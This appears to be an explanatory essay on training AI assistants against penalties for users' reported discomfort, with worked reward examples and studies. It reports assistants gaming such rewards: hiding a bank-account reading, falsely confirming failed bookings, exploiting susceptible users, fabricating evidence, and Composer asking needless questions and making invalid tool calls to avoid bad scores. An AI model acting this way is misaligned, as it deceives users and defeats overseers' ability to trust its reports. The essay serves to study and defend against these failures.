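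Tamber and colleagues found further problems in the lists. In 37 of the 729 examples (5.1%), the reward both encouraged and penalised some of the same text. One hotel booking, for example, had "250 attendees" on both lists. About a tenth of the restricted entries were four characters or shorter, such as "john" or "202", so they could match unrelated text.

They also trained the same small models with each kind of reward. The table gives the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on the PrivacyAlign test scenarios.

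| Training | Leaked information | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

All three rewards reduced leaks, but with the first two, the model also left out more of what the task needed. With the third, the judge with annotations, it did not. In the two other models that Tamber and colleagues trained, this judge also produced the highest share of responses that neither leaked information nor left out what the task needed. One of those models, Qwen3-8B, left out more than before (48.8% compared with 41.2%), so it probably avoided some leaks by saying less.

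These are small models, and even the best remained far behind GPT-5.5, which had neither fault in 63.2% of its responses without this training. Like the reward, the scoring relied on language models that had read annotations. Reading them raised the average kappa between the scoring models from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks, but models that read the same annotations will tend to agree even where the annotations are wrong. On PrivacyLens, which is a useful check, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the other two models improved by only about two percentage points.

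None of this training used discomfort reports, but a developer could use them to choose which cases to show annotators. A user's unease about a budget would then affect training only if annotators who knew what the assistant had done agreed that the assistant had overstepped. To cover influence overreach, the developer could also ask annotators whether the assistant had made a decision that belonged to the user.

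### Writing the expected reaction into a specification

Anthropic has instead described the reaction in words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a heuristic for recognising manipulation. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out, "this is a red flag for manipulation".

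The second part of the heuristic amounts to predicting whether the person would report discomfort after full disclosure. It applies even if the person never finds out, so it could cover influence that real reports would miss. For example, before leaving the sister out of the itinerary, the trip assistant would consider how the user would feel if they learned the omission was deliberate.

Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour and wants all other training to be consistent with it. The constitution's heuristic therefore doesn't depend on collected reports of user discomfort, and a company can include a similar one before its product has any users. The heuristic also comes with a reason, which may help a model apply it to unlabelled cases.

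However, the heuristic concerns only attempts to influence someone, so it wouldn't cover the bank reading or the phone call unless they were part of such an attempt. A broader principle in the constitution comes closer to covering them, since Anthropic holds behaviour that nobody asked for to a higher standard than requested behaviour.

The heuristic also depends on the model predicting people's reactions well. Some users would be upset to learn that an assistant had tactfully encouraged them to see a doctor, even though that isn't manipulation. Others are so used to being steered that they wouldn't mind real manipulation. Anthropic calls the expected reaction a red flag but does not forbid everything that might cause it. This leaves room for such cases, but the model could also use that room to excuse its own manipulation.

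Writing a principle down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The model that sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip had instructions not to submit anything destructive. A developer would still need to compare the model's expectations with what people say when they learn what it did, and discomfort reports would help with that.

### Rare reports with nothing to compare

Reports from volunteers may be too rare to train on easily. Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on a million examples, deliberately raising the share with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take around 100 million messages.

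A discomfort model built this way would greatly overstate how often people complain. If the true report rate is 0.1% but the rate in the training data is 10%, a prediction of 30% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.4%. The developer has to convert predictions to real probabilities before comparing them with a cap, or the cap will have no clear meaning.

Treating every message without a report as acceptable creates another problem, because many uneasy users say nothing. It would be safer to ask a random sample of users whether a message made them uncomfortable and train on their answers, since "no, that was fine" is better evidence than silence that the message was acceptable.

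Each report also concerns a single response, while ordinary preference learning compares two. The user who objected to the bank reading never saw the version that asked first. Dai and colleagues' cost model can learn from single responses as well as pairs, because their raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. For each label, training reduces the penalty

−ln σ(s × C)

where C is the model's score for the response, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. A discomfort model could use "reported" and "not reported" in the same way.

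Without a comparison, though, the model may blame the assistant's conduct for discomfort caused by the subject of the conversation. Users planning a trip to a funeral may report more unease whatever the assistant does. If that adds 0.10 to d for both A and B, it won't affect which wins. But it will raise the average and could push the assistant over its cap, and training might then make it avoid the subject. Han and colleagues saw a similar problem when their model gave low scores to proper refusals because users seldom put hearts on them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

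A developer can create the missing alternative by having the assistant write a version that asks first, and can then show both versions to annotators. This gives a proper comparison, but it records the annotators' view rather than the view of the user who complained.

### Finding the step that caused the unease

The longer a task is, the harder it is to tell which action a user's report of discomfort is about. This is an example of the *credit assignment* problem, the problem of working out which of many steps led to a good or bad result. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant took or proposed 18 actions. If a user said at the end that something had felt wrong, and the developer penalised all 18, the assistant would be penalised for looking up the journey time as well as for reading private messages.

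Comparing many sessions can help identify which action caused the discomfort. Suppose users report discomfort after 30% of trips on which the assistant read the bank account and 5% of the others, whether or not it phoned the airport. Reading the account is then the likely cause. But if the assistant always phones the airport after reading the account, the developer can't tell which action users minded. The developer would have to make the assistant skip one of the actions on some randomly chosen trips, or ask users which one bothered them.

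It is usually simpler to ask users which action made them uncomfortable, provided that they can see a list of actions from the logs. The developer can then penalise only that action. This won't always work, because some unease comes from a combination of actions. A user might accept the assistant reading their bank account and their calendar, but not using both to work out that they are seeing a divorce lawyer.

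Training on norms has not solved this problem either. Tamber and colleagues' annotators judged only the final message, after a series of lookups already part of the scenario. CI-RL also scores only the final text. Either method could teach the trip assistant not to mention the user's balance in an email to the aunt, but neither would teach it not to read the balance.

Signals that aren't tied to any one response are even harder to use. Han and colleagues predicted changes in heart reactions with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, but they warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using it, can be much harder to predict. A user withdrawing an AI's access to a bank account is a signal of this kind.

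### Averaging away minorities

A discomfort model that predicts the average reaction will underestimate how strongly some people object. In the earlier example of an assistant that tells relatives when a user will arrive, 5.9% of all users objected, but 80% of those who had left an abusive partner did. With λ = 2, the average penalty is 0.118, so if the feature adds 0.2 to the reward, the assistant will keep using it for everyone. For the users at risk, the penalty should be 1.6, which is eight times the gain.

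Tamber and colleagues recognise this problem in their own work. They point out that people may disagree because their privacy norms differ, not just because they make different mistakes, so a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement. Their annotators came from more than 20 countries but all spoke fluent English. Most training scenarios had only two or three annotators. With two, a view held by 5% of people would come up in about one scenario in ten.

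Their judge does at least receive each annotator's answers and reasons separately. If one annotator writes that a message could reveal someone's location to a violent ex-partner, the judge can give this weight even if the other annotator saw no problem. But it still has to combine their views into one score, and its instructions leave the weighting to it.

The developer could instead set a separate cap for each group, or limit discomfort among the users most likely to object. Both require some idea of who those users are, and searching people's messages for signs of abuse would be a more serious data overreach than the one it was meant to prevent. Individual settings avoid this problem. Lan suggests that the lists of required and restricted information could vary by user or organisation, so a user could restrict their arrival time without explaining why. For users who haven't set anything,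 the assistant could ask before telling anyone where they will be. This would slightly annoy most users but protect people whose objections wouldn't show up in the average.

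## What a model learns when discomfort is penalised

The penalty in r − λd depends on whether users report discomfort, and they can report only what they notice and mind. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making users less likely to notice or object to the assistant's conduct, without improving that conduct.

In the earlier example, the assistant read the user's bank account to fill in the trip budget in response A, and asked the user for a figure in response B. In a third response, C, it reads the account without saying so. The budget is as good as A's, so the reward is the same, but few users realise where the figure came from.

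| Response | Reward (r) | Predicted discomfort (d) | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads the account, and the user can tell | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| B: asks the user for a figure | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| C: reads the account and doesn't say so | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

If C weren't available, a developer could make B win by setting λ above 1.6. But B can't beat C at any λ, because B and C have the same predicted discomfort. The penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, so C stays 0.4 ahead. Raising λ only increases C's lead over A.

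A cap on average discomfort doesn't help either. With a cap of 0.10 and only A and B to choose from, the assistant read the account on about a fifth of trips. C's discomfort is only 0.05, so by choosing C the assistant could read the account on every trip and stay under the cap.

The assistant generates many versions of each itinerary during training, and some happen to leave out a line such as "based on your recent transactions". Those versions score higher, so training makes the omission more common without the assistant having to plan a deception.

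The developer could train the discomfort model on reports from people who had seen a list of the assistant's actions. C's predicted discomfort would then be at least as high as A's, and B would win at λ = 2. But this works only if the discomfort model also receives the action log when it scores a new response. If it receives only the itinerary, it can't detect the bank reading from C's text.

### Hiding what went wrong

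The nearest evidence comes from models trained on approval or engagement rather than discomfort. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded. Other times it tried to talk them out of the trip or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

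Like response C, the false confirmation gets a better score by keeping the user uninformed. A real traveller would eventually find out about the missing flight, so a developer could discourage this lie by asking for ratings later. Later ratings may not help in the case where the assistant read the user's bank account, because that user may never find out.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations so that the assistant wouldn't learn from them. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the assistant from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. It instead learned the harder-to-detect tactic of steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

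The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour in the other settings, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material, yet the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline examples that remained. Adding standard safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on safety benchmarks, which could have given a developer false confidence.

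### Behaving well only with people who complain

Even an assistant that can't hide its actions could lower the penalty by treating users differently. Suppose 30% of users always report the bank reading and 70% never do. At λ = 2, asking everyone for a figure scores 0.7. Asking only the users who complain, and reading everyone else's account, scores

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.05

This suits users who really don't mind. But the silent 70% may also include people who didn't notice, or who have given up complaining.

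Williams and colleagues found that models can learn to single out a small group of users. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The assistant learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It identified them from their background information, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. The trained model did no worse than the original on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language.

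Penalising discomfort would leave users who rarely complain at risk of overreach. A company whose testers readily report problems might therefore see only the assistant's best behaviour.

Larger models don't always avoid this problem. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

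| Setting | Correlation between model size and exploitation of susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Life coaching for people with ongoing problems | −0.84 |
| General advice about trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Questions about politics | +0.72 |

In the first setting, the instructions told the model that it was a therapist and described the user's vulnerability. In the advice setting, the model had to infer that vulnerability from how eagerly the user sought approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at exploiting subtle cues. A user's tone might also reveal whether they are likely to complain.

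Testing the models beforehand would not have identified the risky ones. Three of the Qwen models treated both groups alike at first, then diverged widely during training. Only one of seven safety benchmarks, a test for sycophancy, was much help in predicting exploitation, and only in some settings.

The training method may also affect what a model learns. Williams and colleagues picked the best- and worst-rated conversations from pools of 160, so a rare harmful tactic could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt, which makes such a tactic less likely to appear. Both studies used small models and simulated users, so neither can show how often a leading assistant would use harmful tactics on real people.

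### Soothing the user

An assistant could also admit what it did in a way that discourages complaint. If it said "I took a quick peek at your finances so you can relax and enjoy your trip!", the user would know it had read their bank information, but might be less likely to report discomfort than after a plain statement.

Han and colleagues found that when Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so an answer could score well by sounding warm. A discomfort penalty could reward a chatbot for using warmth to cover up bad conduct, though Han and colleagues don't report that Meta's chatbot did this.

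An older experiment suggests that training on feelings can also improve behaviour. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. For each turn, the chatbot produced 20 possible replies, and a classifier chose the one most likely to get a particular reaction from the user.

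| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Insincere replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| Any further reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| A joyful reply of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

Optimising the chatbot to get any reply at all made it more provocative, while optimising it for joy halved its controversial replies. A penalty on discomfort might also remove some behaviour that users dislike for good reason. But the version optimised for joy was no more sincere than the original, and Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy can prevent people from discussing serious matters such as social injustice.

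### Asking too often and doing too little

An assistant should ask before reading a bank account. But if questions reduce its reward only slightly and unwelcome actions reduce it a lot, it may ask about everything. Suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.05 and predicted discomfort by 0.03. At λ = 2, that drop in discomfort adds 0.06, which outweighs the 0.05 lost, so the assistant would ask before all 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Since people approve most permission prompts, the extra questions might do little to protect them.

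Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, saw something similar in a real product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

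Different rewards can encourage a chatbot to ask fewer or more questions. The two chatbots Meta trained on users' heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, probably because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, asking the user a question raised the reward in the two advice settings. Developers can't assume that a discomfort penalty will produce the right number of questions, so they should track that number separately.

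An assistant can also avoid complaints by taking no initiative. If it never phones the airport, it can't make anyone uncomfortable by calling. Users often don't know what help they missed, so the reward may not discourage this, even though users value useful help. A user who would have been grateful to hear that their flight was cancelled won't mark down an itinerary because the assistant didn't make a call they never thought of.

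Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests to tools, such as a file reader, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid requests. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those requests as bad examples. A developer who collects discomfort reports should be just as careful about sessions with missing logs, because leaving them out could reward the assistant for actions that aren't logged.

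### Scoring the conduct as well

The most direct defence is to penalise the action itself. Let o be 1 if the log shows that the assistant read the account without permission and 0 otherwise, and let κ be the size of the penalty. The score becomes

r − λd − κo

Before κ is subtracted, C scores 0.4 more than B, so B wins once κ is above 0.4. At λ = 2 and κ = 0.5, A scores 0.1, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.6. If the check catches only half of the unauthorised readings, the average penalty halves, so κ has to be above 0.8. Even a κ above 0.8 may not be enough if the assistant learns which readings the check misses.

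In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar penalty. They trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

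The reward depended on the juror's reaction, regardless of how the prosecutor achieved it. With a sceptical juror, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six. The models also put more pressure on the juror to change its mind.

Wei and colleagues then had a language model check each case for 11 improper tactics, such as fabrication and threats, and took 0.3 off the reward for each one it found. This cut the average number of improper tactics by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Starting the training with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model increased the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%.

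The penalty also made the models less persuasive than they could have been. When trained with the penalty but without the honest examples, the smaller model shifted the juror's belief 27% more than it had before training. When Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion alone, the improvement was about 75%, though they used simpler instructions.

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. That is discouraging for the trip assistant, because response C succeeds by keeping the user misinformed. The same kind of automated check supplied the penalty and counted the remaining tactics, so some of the apparent improvement may come from tactics worded in ways the check missed.

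Gentler measures were less effective. Telling the models which tactics were improper helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. The models sometimes noted in their written reasoning that a tactic was prohibited just before they used it. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many improper tactics as before.

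A penalty on logged actions works best for data and action overreach, since influence overreach may leave nothing improper in the log.

### Using reports only to find cases

A developer could also stop penalising discomfort and use the reports only to choose which cases human judges assess against norms. Soothing explanations would then help the assistant less, because the judges would know what it had done.

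Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of outside judges. An assistant usually knows a lot about its user but nothing about the person who will later assess the conversation, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. It could still learn tactics that work on most judges.

But if the developer finds cases only through reports, the judges will never see response C, so the developer should also send them a sample of sessions without reports. The judges may also disagree or make mistakes, and training on their decisions will reproduce those mistakes.

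### Keeping an alarm out of training

A developer can also keep some discomfort reports out of training and use them to detect problems, because training on a signal can make it less reliable, as Meta's results illustrate. Han and colleagues suggested using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. The predictions had been accurate for ten versions that Meta hadn't trained directly on them. When Meta did train on them, the new versions received more hearts, as predicted, but one also said goodbye for no reason. A heart was therefore no longer such good evidence of a good conversation.

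Holding back half of the ordinary reports would reveal whether the assistant was exploiting errors in the discomfort model, but it wouldn't reveal concealment, because an assistant that hid the bank reading would reduce reports in both halves. The alarm has to measure something that concealment can't improve, so the developer should show people what the log recorded before asking how they feel about it.

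Suppose a company does this with 2,000 users of the current assistant and 2,000 users of a new version, and 5% of the first group report discomfort. If the two versions were equally good, the gap between the groups would exceed about 1.4 percentage points only one time in 20. With 200 users in each group, the figure is about 4.3 points. A threshold of two points would be reasonable for the larger test but would cause many false alarms in the smaller one.

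The company also needs a fixed limit on the rate. If each version is one percentage point worse than the last, most of the changes will pass, but after ten releases the rate will have risen from 5% to 15%.

Averages aren't suitable for rare, serious harms. If the assistant reveals a user's location to a violent ex-partner on one trip in 5,000, a test with 2,000 users has only about a 33% chance of including such a case. For harms like this, one confirmed case should be enough to stop the launch.

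A sudden fall in ordinary reports can be a warning too. If a new version of the assistant reads bank accounts without permission as often as the old one, but the share of affected users who complain drops from 30% to 5%, the new version may be better at hiding what it does.

The reviewers should judge the cases before they see how the new version affected usage or ratings, and should be able to stop a launch without the product team's agreement. Otherwise a clear rise in approval can easily outweigh a vague but correct concern, as happened with GPT-4o.

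### How OpenAI has applied its commitment

After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a release even if it could measure them only indirectly or qualitatively. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, although they may not react as most users do.

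OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with part of this commitment. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. That combination resembles response C, but there is no public evidence that training on users' reactions caused it.

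OpenAI did block a launch over behaviour, but it had test results to justify the decision. Stopping a launch would be harder when the metrics look good and testers merely feel uneasy. There appears to be no public example of OpenAI doing so since it made the commitment. There could be private ones, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a model on a tester's hunch.

### The case against an alarm

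If discomfort reports are used only to detect a fault and never in training, the fault stays in the model. When the trip assistant fails the test, users are protected from the new version, but the company still has a model that reads bank accounts without permission, and its own staff may be using it. According to Ray, Saachi Jain of OpenAI told reporters that the company wants development to be safe internally as well as after release. To fix the model, developers need to know what upset people, and the reports they kept out of training may be their best source.

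Once they use the alarm to guide repairs, however, it starts to influence the model after all. Suppose that each attempted repair has a 20% chance of stopping the bank reading, a 10% chance of merely hiding it from the alarm, and a 70% chance of doing neither. The developers keep trying until the alarm is silent. The chance that the version they release still reads the account is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 33%

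If a separate check of the logs catches 80% of the versions that hide the reading, only 2% of attempts hide it and still pass both tests. The chance that a version that passes both tests is hiding the reading then falls to 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%.

A few launch decisions a year put much less pressure on a model than millions of scored responses, but the difference shrinks when a company releases often. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, which would allow about 1,750 release decisions a year. If the same alarm influenced all of them, it would act much like a training signal.

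Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the behaviour that users object to, rather than just reducing complaints. If users object to the assistant reading their bank account, the company can require permission before the assistant opens it, and enforce this in the software that controls access so that the assistant can't get around the rule by changing its wording. The company can then test the repaired version with new users and new tasks. It should reserve one set of tests for a final check and never use that set to choose between versions. If the model fails the final check, the company will need a new set, because the next repair will be based on the results of the old one.
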